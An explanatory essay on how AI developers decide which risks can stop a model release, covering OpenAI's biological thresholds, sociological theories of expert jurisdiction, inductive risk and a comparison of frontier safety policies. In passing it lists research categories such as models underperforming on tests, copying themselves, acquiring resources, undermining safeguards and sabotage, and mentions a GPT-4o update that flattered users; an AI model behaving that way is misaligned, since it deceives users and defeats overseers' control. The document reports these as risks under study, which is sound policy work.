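# How AI Risks Are Sorted into Ethics or Engineering, and Which of Them Can Stop a Release

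## What a deployment gate is and how the question can be tested

AI companies test their most capable models before releasing them, and some of the results can delay a release. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its written policy on severe risks, commits the company to holding back any model that could help a novice make a known biological threat until safeguards reduce the risk enough. The framework does not cover biased answers, and OpenAI lists "preventing bias in our products" among the things it studies separately. OpenAI does test for political bias. According to the news report *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT* (2025), the company asked ChatGPT about 100 topics, such as immigration, wording the question for each topic with five different slants. A poor score on that test triggers nothing under the framework, though OpenAI's leaders can still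 choose to hold a model back.

The reason the two risks are treated so differently is open to dispute. Perhaps people see bias as a matter of values, and an issue seen that way can no longer stop a release. There are also more ordinary explanations, and testing any of these explanations requires terms with fixed definitions.

A *deployment gate* is a decision point at which someone has the authority to stop a developer from releasing a model or putting it to wider use, including use inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and which could block use by its own staff. The safety report published with the model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes this change. Gates may also move earlier, into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,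 published the same month, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Other developers have comparable policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists among their shared elements a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the means of containing them.

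*Blocking authority* is the power of a person, body, test or rule to stop or delay a release, as opposed to advising on it.

A *value-laden issue* is a concern that people treat as mainly a matter of contested judgements about what is right, fair or good, whatever facts it also involves. The definition depends on how people treat the issue because the issues themselves do not divide cleanly. Researchers can measure bias by counting how often a model's answers lean one way, and deciding how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable requires a value judgement, however good the laboratory data. Some also count bias as a safety matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists inequality worsened by biased outputs as a safety risk, alongside offensive cyber capabilities.

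### Four powers over a release

A safety team that is said to have "signed off" on a model, or "failed to stop" it, may have held any of four different powers. A team with the power to advise sees the evidence and gives a view, which the decision-maker may ignore. A team with the power to delay can hold the launch until something happens, such as another round of testing, but not indefinitely. A team with the power to require changes can set conditions on the launch, and a team with a veto can refuse it outright.

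The power to delay or veto a release counts as blocking authority. The power to require changes counts only if the release must wait for them. A release can be delayed and then made subject to a condition. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks, and that it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

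Formal powers can overstate or understate how much influence someone has over a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A request is formally only advice, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government. A veto is weaker if its holder owes their job to the person whose plans they would block.

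### OpenAI's gate for biological capability

The decision process starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm could happen. In biology, OpenAI's main concern is that people with only basic technical training and no state backing could carry out attacks with known agents, and that such attacks would become more likely and more frequent. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different functions, reviews and approves the threat model.

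OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention if connected to laboratory equipment. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

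The company then runs automated evaluations and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" fixed beforehand. One of the tests in OpenAI's report on Astra is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves and built three questions around errors in each, making 156 questions on 52 procedures. Twelve independent experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44% before any adjustment for questions it refused. The tests for Critical are newer, and their thresholds have a weaker basis. In one, the model predicts how mutations alter a human protein's function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 on R², a statistical measure of fit, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it concedes that setting a threshold for the task "is difficult". Astra reached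 0.40. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical in biology and chemistry.

Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report for SAG, which may find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert probing or a laboratory study. The finding is partly a judgement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company treated that product as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card records the same decision for gpt-5-thinking.

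For a model at High, staff also write a Safeguards Report that lists each way the harm could still happen, the safeguard against it, how well that safeguard works and the remaining risk. Safeguards may include training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, or limiting access to trusted users. SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different form of release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

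SAG's recommendations are advisory. OpenAI's leadership, which the policy defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without SAG, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, as well as the chair, who has the final say within the group. The board of directors oversees leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in September 2024 that this committee would have authority to delay launches over safety concerns. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the board the power to reverse leadership's decisions.

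OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers back to the same decision rules. In it, OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk is higher than the company itself judges acceptable, unless further measures reduce that risk enough.

OpenAI's own rules also let it relax the gate if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Who does the testing is partly in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leads for cybersecurity,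 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The suspicion that an ethical label costs an issue its power to block a release runs together three claims.

The *exclusion claim* is that companies leave value-laden issues out of their gates. Anyone can check it against the written policies, but they have to judge how value-laden each issue is before looking at where the companies put it. Otherwise they might call an issue value-laden because it sits outside the gate, which would make the claim true by definition.

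The *labelling claim* is that companies leave these issues out because of how people describe them. This is much harder to establish, and a correlation between label and position is not enough. Better evidence would be an issue whose label changed, and then its position, while the facts about it stayed the same. Researchers could also describe the same risk in two ways and ask people whether it should stop a release. Internal records of the reasons for a decision would help too, although the reasons people write down may not be their actual reasons.

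The *consequence claim* is that issues outside the gates seldom stop a release. It can be tested against the record of models that companies delayed, altered or withdrew. The test should compare how often issues outside the gates and risks inside them stop releases, because the risks inside may not stop many either. The record may also be incomplete, since a company that briefly holds a model back over an awkward finding has little reason to announce it.

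If companies exclude bias only because they think its harm is smaller, the exclusion claim is true but the labelling claim is false. If leaders regularly hold models back over issues that no policy mentions, exclusion matters less than it seems to.

### The rival explanations

Biased answers and help with biological weapons differ in almost every respect that could matter, so comparing them cannot show whether labeling a risk as ethics or engineering affects whether it can stop a release. Several of these differences are already combined in OpenAI's conditions for gating a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A useful test needs cases where the label and the other factors would lead to different decisions.

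Severity may explain why some risks can stop a release and others cannot. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If severity explains the pattern, minor technical faults should be unable to stop a release, as bias is, while a value-laden issue that could credibly lead to mass harm should be able to. Severity is hard to compare, however, because a biased model may do a small harm to each of a great many people, and people disagree about whether to add those harms up or count only sudden catastrophes. A fair test would compare issues that are about equally severe by either method.

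If difficulty of measurement keeps issues out of gates, they should enter soon after someone builds a good test for them, and risks that nobody would call soft should also stay out when they lack one. Nuclear weapons are a possible example. OpenAI does not currently gate that risk, and it explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The political-bias test is evidence against this explanation, though a score for political slant is not a direct measure of harm. A company may also build tests mainly for risks that it has already decided to gate, so a missing test can as easily be a result of the exclusion as its cause.

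A third possibility is that companies gate the risks they cannot fix after release. Nobody can recall a pathogen, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI also does much of its safety work after release. Its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes teams that set usage policies, monitor behaviour in production and pass what they learn back to teams working earlier in development. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies. If this explanation is right, we would expect developers to apply stricter gates to bias and emotional dependence in models with published weights than in models they host themselves.

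If legal duty determines which risks can stop a release, gates should change when a law takes effect and differ between jurisdictions, and they should cover value-laden issues wherever legislators have named them. For example, OpenAI's framework for regulators covers harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale, but the company's own Preparedness Framework does not. Even a close match between gates and the law would not fully explain how risks are sorted, because legislators also sort risks and may rely on the same labels.

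Commercial cost can mean the expense of the gate itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to the company's frontier research, and puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power monitored. OpenAI accepted those costs for a cybersecurity risk, so expense alone does not prevent a company from setting a gate. Cost can also mean losing something customers want. Hardly any customers pay for help with a pathogen, but many may like a warm and agreeable chatbot. On this account, a company that earns its money from long conversations should resist a gate on emotional dependence more than one that sells coding tools, regardless of which company calls the issue ethical, and both should loosen their gates when a competitor pulls ahead.

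## Theories of how experts divide up problems

Explanations based on severity, law or cost assume that some risks are engineering problems and others are ethical ones. Sociologists and philosophers of science have studied how experts come to sort problems this way, and who gets to decide as a result. Their main works are older than today's AI companies, so applying them to a model release means extending them.

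### Boundary-work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe their work when they want something from the public, rather than the philosophers' old question of what makes science special. He introduced the term *boundary-work* for the effort to distinguish science or engineering from other activities in order to gain or protect authority.

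Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who ran the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public money and university places for science. The churches and the engineers stood in his way. The churches had power over education, and many people credited Britain's industrial success to self-taught engineers who had never needed scientific research. When Tyndall argued against the churches, he described science as useful and empirical, something anyone could check against the facts. When he argued against the engineers, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like the study of Homer. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but science really is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall stressed whichever side helped him at the time, so Gieryn does not conclude that he was dishonest.

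Tyndall sometimes lost a decision even when he described science well. In 1866 he became scientific adviser to the Board of Trade, a government department, on lighting Britain's lighthouses. He wanted more fundamental research and complained that the Board's engineers had closed their minds to new ideas. The engineers were content to decide with what they already knew. The Board followed the engineers, who held senior civil posts, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

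Gieryn's other historical case is phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that phrenologists had religious and political aims, made claims too vague to test and appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. The campaign worked. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, failed to get a university chair in logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section of his own. But phrenology also had real faults. When a critic's measurements contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science and did not need exact figures. So excluding a rival is not necessarily unjustified just because the group that does it gains from it.

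On this account, the people who control a release would describe the risks they test for as technical and rival concerns as politics or philosophy. Their description should also change with the opponent. For example, a company might call its evaluations rigorous science when ethicists ask for a say, and a matter of expert judgement when a regulator asks for fixed pass marks. Doing both would be good evidence of boundary-work. However, the lighthouse dispute suggests that people's power to block may come from the position they already hold, and that they may add the description later to defend it.

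### Jurisdiction

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described occupations as competing for problems. *Jurisdiction* is a profession's or agency's recognised claim to define and handle a kind of problem. Professions support such claims by classifying the problem (diagnosis), reasoning about it (inference) and acting on it (treatment).

Suppose some people talk to a chatbot for hours every day and become distressed when they cannot. A clinical psychologist might diagnose dependence, reason from studies of compulsive behaviour and recommend limits on use. A machine-learning engineer might diagnose a fault in training that taught the model to please people too much, and recommend retraining it. A product manager might interpret the heavy use as customer loyalty and recommend no change. Each diagnosis involves different evidence and a different remedy, so the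 choice of diagnosis largely determines who handles the problem.

Few professions win full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists the compromises that Abbott identified. One profession may work under another's direction, or do the work while the other controls the underlying knowledge. Two professions may divide a task as equals, or serve different clients. In the weakest arrangement, a profession has only an advisory role, with a right to interpret or partly modify what another does. An ethics team that reviews a model and writes recommendations has this role.

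Kroezen and colleagues used the theory to review 124 publications on nurses' right to prescribe medicines, traditionally a task for doctors. Seven of the countries they covered had introduced the right by 2011. Some let nurses prescribe independently, while others required a doctor's supervision. Nurses seemed to gain wider rights where the push for change came from a wish for efficiency. Cost can therefore shift jurisdiction even when the task stays much the same, so a struggle between professions over AI releases could still have a commercial explanation.

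Abbott's theory suggests that authority to block a model release will go to the people whose diagnosis comes with a treatment the company can apply before launch. A team that can only report that a model is unfair would be in a weaker position than a team that can report a failed test and a way to pass it. An essay on AI regulation from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly warns that managing risk mainly by testing models and adding safeguards to them suits large technology companies and the technical experts they employ, and neglects other people whose knowledge could prevent harm. Those other people are also claiming a part in the work. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), for example, sets out roles for social workers in AI companies and in policy.

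Abbott's theory is hard to test. A later review of his book, also titled *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can show where professions will fight over a problem but not which will win. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, found no measurable parameters in Abbott's concept of jurisdiction. To compare health systems in 31 European countries, they had to add six of their own, including nurses' education and how far nurses could act without a doctor. Comparable measures for an AI company might be whether an ethics team sees a model before launch and whether anyone must answer the team's objections.

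### Questions that science can ask but not answer

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that science cannot answer some questions of fact, which he called "trans-scientific". One of his examples is the effect of low doses of radiation. If the effects seen at high doses shrink in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies had accepted, should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Confirming this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Even at the 60% level it would take 195 million, which is still far too many for any laboratory. Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can estimate the chance by multiplying the failure rates of components, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way the reactor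 might fail, and nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to find out.

Weinberg also considered the behaviour of particular individuals trans-scientific, because it varies too much to predict. He said the same of questions about what is worth doing, because they depend on values, and of much of engineering, because engineers work to deadlines with incomplete data. Engineers usually compensate by building for the worst conditions they can imagine, as far as the budget allows.

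He said scientists should settle the questions that science can answer, through debate and peer review. Where the evidence could not settle a question, he favoured a formal hearing like the ones US boards held before licensing a nuclear reactor, in which opponents could cross-examine the applicant. Politicians should decide questions of value. For the supersonic airliner, which was controversial at the time, scientists could say whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, a hearing could examine whether the exhaust would damage the ozone layer, and politicians should decide whether to build it.

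Under Weinberg's scheme, scientists would score a model's answers to questions about laboratory work. A hearing would consider whether releasing the model would lead to more biological attacks, and elected politicians would decide whether its benefits justified the risk. OpenAI decides all of this internally, within the limits of the law. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for risks that companies don't allow to stop a release because no good test for them exists. More research could produce some of the missing tests, but where no test is possible, someone has to decide who should judge the risk without one.

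Weinberg assumed that people could find the border between science and policy by looking carefully enough. Jasanoff, in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), studied American disputes over chemicals that cause cancer and found people fighting over where the border lay. Scientists, officials and interest groups all used terms such as "trans-science", "risk assessment" and "peer review" to claim the right to interpret the evidence. Whether a question was called science or policy determined whether it went to scientists or officials. If Jasanoff is right, control over a release can change hands when people reclassify a risk, even if they have learned nothing new about it. This is close to the labelling claim, which holds that how people describe an issue decides whether it can block a release. Weinberg's scheme adds a standard for judging the classification, because on his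 view a company could put a question in the wrong category.

### The 1983 separation

One of the chemicals in dispute was formaldehyde, then common in particle board and insulation. As Mayo (1988) recounts, a toxicology institute told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in November 1980 that formaldehyde causes cancer in laboratory rats. A panel of scientists confirmed the finding and concluded that people should presume a risk to humans. The EPA under Anne Gorsuch nevertheless declined to make the chemical a priority for regulation, but her successor, William Ruckelshaus, made it one. A timeline by Putnam and Graham shows that other authorities also disagreed. The consumer safety regulator banned formaldehyde foam insulation, but a court overturned the ban. Another court forced the workplace safety regulator to act, and the regulator cut its limit from 3 parts per million to 1 and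 later to 0.75.

Critics suspected that Gorsuch's EPA had let politics influence how it interpreted the science. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, proposed a remedy in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. *Risk assessment* would establish the facts in four steps: whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is. *Risk management* would then decide what to do about the risk, taking account of costs, law and public values. Ruckelshaus made separating the two one of his main goals. OpenAI's process is similar in that staff report on a model's capabilities and leaders decide whether to release it.

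Under this separation, an official who wants to permit a chemical has to say openly that the risk is worth taking, and cannot quietly lower the estimate. The separation also protects assessors who have unwelcome results. But assessors have to make assumptions about questions the data do not settle, such as whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats at high doses also harms people at low ones. They usually assume that it does, as a precaution, and this is partly a policy choice. Critics therefore argued that the separation hid values inside the assessment, where the public was less likely to look for them.

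The Council had recognised much of this problem. Its report described the choice of assumptions as partly a matter of policy and asked agencies to write down their rules for choosing them. It recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, but advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation. The argument continued after the report. By Jasanoff's later count, the US government commissioned more than a dozen studies of risk in fifteen years from the National Academy of Sciences, the Council's parent body. One of them, published in 1996, recommended that affected people help frame the assessment.

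### Inductive risk

Philosophers had already made a more general version of this criticism. *Inductive risk* is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence. Because of this risk, deciding how much evidence to require is partly a value judgement. Richard Rudner set out the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He observed that we require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse.

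The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. How bad it would be to be wrong is a question of value.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. His second premise is hard to deny. No finite experiment can prove that something is harmless, as Weinberg's mice illustrate. Fixing one standard for everything, such as 95% confidence, doesn't refute the third premise, because applying the same standard to drugs and to belt buckles is itself a choice about which errors to tolerate. The fourth premise holds even when a law or a company's accounts put a price on each error, since legislators or managers had to choose whose losses to count.

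Richard Jeffrey disputed the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists do not need to accept any hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and leave others to act on that figure. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and an error would have different consequences in each, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. AI companies face this difficulty too. A company may release the same model first to its own staff, then to a few vetted customers, then to the public, and the consequences of an error would differ at each stage.

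The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless model costs c and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs L, and that a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, then releasing it has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Blocking is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as saying:

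**Block when p > c / (c + L).**

The cut-off is 10% if a wrongful release is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge is run on 1,000 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test flags 4 of those 5 and about 100 of the 995 harmless ones, so a flagged model has roughly a 4% chance of being dangerous. A company that puts L at 9c should release a flagged model, because releasing has an expected loss of 0.36c and blocking has an expected loss of 0.96c. A company that puts L at 99c should block the same model, because releasing it has an expected loss of 3.96c. Both companies have the same test result and the same probability, and they disagree only about how bad the errors are.

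Jeffrey could accept all of this, because the evaluators would report 4% and someone else would supply c and L. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of 4% means accepting the claim that the probability is 4%. But a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a further claim about it. Heather Douglas gave a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed to studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at different times and reported different numbers of tumours. They had to decide how to classify borderline cases before anyone could calculate a probability. Counting them as tumours risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a real danger.

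AI evaluators face the same kind of choice when a model gives laboratory advice that is nearly right. If they count such answers as successes, the test flags more models, both dangerous and harmless, and the 4% changes. Reporting results under both rules could reduce the problem, but evaluators would still have to choose which tests to run and when to stop. In any case, Jeffrey's reply applies only to the person who reports the probability. A deployment gate has to end in a decision about whether to release the model, so whoever sets its cut-off makes a value judgement. OpenAI made one when it set one of its biology thresholds at the score of an 80th-percentile expert, though it could have used the average expert's score.

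A company therefore cannot justify leaving bias out of its gate just by saying that bias involves values, because the gate for biological weapons involves them too. The formula still gives reasons to treat the two risks differently, and none of them depends on what the risks are called. For example, risks that the company can quickly reverse should block fewer releases. If it can withdraw a model after a tenth of the damage, a loss of 99c falls to 9.9c and the cut-off rises from 1% to about 9%.

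The formula fits some ethical concerns badly, however. It assumes that blocking a harmful model loses nothing, although a block always delays whatever good the model would have done. If blocking loses c whether or not the model is harmful, the rule becomes p > c / L. The change hardly matters for a rare catastrophe. But many people would say that some bias in a language model is close to certain, and when p is near 1 the rule is roughly to block whenever L is larger than c. More testing may show how large the bias is, but someone still has to decide how its harm compares with the good lost by waiting.

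### What counts as safety

Companies say their release gates are for "safety", so the meaning of that word affects which concerns seem to belong there. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The field then includes bias, privacy and misinformation as well as terrorism and uncontrolled AI. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but find that these researchers often talk as if AI safety were only about future catastrophes or only a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the label affects which researchers count as experts and join political discussions.

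Their definition would make it harder to dismiss bias as somebody else's subject, but it would not settle what should block a release. If every harm is a safety matter, a release gate still needs a test to separate harms that justify a delay from those that do not, and the dispute about severity would continue over that test.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that AI researchers have broadened the meaning of "safe". In the safety science behind many industrial standards, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI research the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to a person's wellbeing. Psychologists call this "concept creep". Their standard example is bullying, which once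 meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a stronger child and now includes single or unintended acts between adults. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good or bad overall.

Fearnley and Habli say that even safety in their narrow sense involves value judgements, because people must decide which risks are acceptable. This sense covers help with a biological weapon but not most forms of bias, which roughly matches the companies' gates. Fearnley and Habli also count speculative risks of extinction as an extension of the concept, although extinction would plainly harm human health. OpenAI's newer gate for models that may not behave as intended therefore goes beyond traditional safety engineering, at least where the worry is a future loss of control. A company that already uses the word "safety" that broadly cannot exclude bias just by appealing to tradition.

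Policymakers have also used the word "safety" in different ways. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which treated preventing discrimination as part of making systems safe, with SB 1047, a California bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared concept that each group interprets in its own way. This lets people who disagree about the risks support the same institution, but it also makes promises hard to check. If a company says it will not release an unsafe model, a civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity expert may both be reassured but expect the promise to cover different harms.

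*Building and Governing AI Systems* describes how the preferred name for the whole subject has also changed, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety. These changes could in principle help test the labelling claim. But the models changed in the same years, so a concern that lost influence may have done so because newer dangers were greater.

### Do the methods really differ?

The best argument against all these theories is that ethics and engineering differ for good reasons. A laboratory procedure either works or fails, and experts with opposite politics will usually agree which. To measure political bias in an answer about immigration, someone first has to say what a neutral answer would be, and no experiment can settle people's disagreements about that. Engineers can also specify a fix for a technical problem and check that it worked. On this view, companies let biological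 risk block a release because they have a way to decide whether a model has passed, while doing the same for bias would only let whoever wrote the test impose their opinions.

Schönfelder and Nilsen explain that Abbott thought some features of a task come from technology or organisation, while others come from a culture's habit of giving the task to a certain group. A theory that explained the division of tasks only as a contest for power would miss the part that comes from the work itself.

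The difference in method is smaller, however, in release decisions than in research. Experts may agree on whether a procedure works but have no experiment that shows how many attacks a model would cause. Some value-laden issues are also fairly easy to measure in part. Researchers can count how often a model gives worse advice to people with certain names, and most people who disagree about immigration would still call that a fault. They can also follow heavy users of a chatbot and record how many lose sleep or stop seeing friends. In both cases, a company could set a cut-off in advance and delay the release if the model exceeded it.

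Where people disagree about what counts as harm, a single pass mark written by the company's engineers would be hard to defend. Weinberg would have sent such a question to a hearing or to elected politicians, and either could be given the power to stop a release. The difference in method is therefore a reason to give the decision to someone other than the engineers, but it does not explain why a company would leave a concern without any check that can stop a release.

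## Which risks the labs' written policies allow to stop a release

Companies state in their frontier safety frameworks which risks can stop a release. OpenAI has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it added for regulators in May 2026. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

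None of these policies lets bias or emotional dependence on a chatbot stop a release, so the exclusion claim is true of both. The policies also leave out several technical risks, so this doesn't show that the companies excluded bias and emotional dependence because they are ethical issues.

### What each company lists

OpenAI's framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. For self-improvement, High means the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only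 specific requirement at that level is tighter security within the company, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. The framework can therefore track a technical risk without setting any specific condition on a release until that risk reaches Critical.

OpenAI names five more risks as Research Categories, which it studies but which cannot yet hold up a release by themselves. All five are technical subjects. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The others are models that act alone for long periods, underperform on tests, copy themselves and acquire resources, or undermine their safeguards. Some of these risks can add to the requirements that a Tracked Category imposes. For example, if a model is already High in one, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

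Bias and emotional well-being appear only in passing, among the things OpenAI studies outside the framework. This arrangement goes back to 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* described the framework as one piece of a wider approach to safety that also included work on "bias, hallucination, and misuse". Almost anyone would call hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as facts, an engineering fault, but OpenAI handled it, like bias, outside the process that can stop a release. In its update for the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) used the term "non-frontier risks" for problems outside its work on frontier risks, a label that does not depend on whether a problem is ethical or technical.

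Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, which the company describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its four thresholds concern:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
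- sabotage by AI systems that have wide access and some autonomy, if it would make a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

This list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI delayed Astra over that risk. The gap seems unlikely to mean that Anthropic regards hacking as a question of values.

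Anthropic covers all other risks in one sentence: "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns." A usage policy sets rules for customers. It can forbid an employer to discriminate, but it includes no test of whether the model ranks applicants unfairly when the employer doesn't mean to discriminate. Societal impacts research might find that it does, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Anthropic to wait for the results before releasing a model.

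Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might evade human control. The framework sets no critical capability level for discrimination or emotional dependence.

| Policy | Risks that can stop a release | Risks sent elsewhere | Where they go | Who decides | Does the commitment bind? |
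|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Bias, emotional well-being, persuasion; nuclear weapons and the other Research Categories | Behaviour and usage rules, product research and monitoring; further study for the technical risks | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Voluntary, with an exception if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards |
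| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control; harmful manipulation in principle | Much of harmful manipulation | Mainly monitoring after release | As above; the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes | Responds to legal duties, but OpenAI judges what risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | "Other concerns", which the policy does not list | Usage Policy and societal impacts research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a separate trust | Voluntary, with firm promises to delay in two situations |
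| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research | Harms below its severe-risk levels | Google's wider responsibility practices | Internal governance bodies | Voluntary |

### How firmly the companies promise to stop

Anthropic's promise used to be simpler. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

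Version 3.0, from February 2026, loosened it. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

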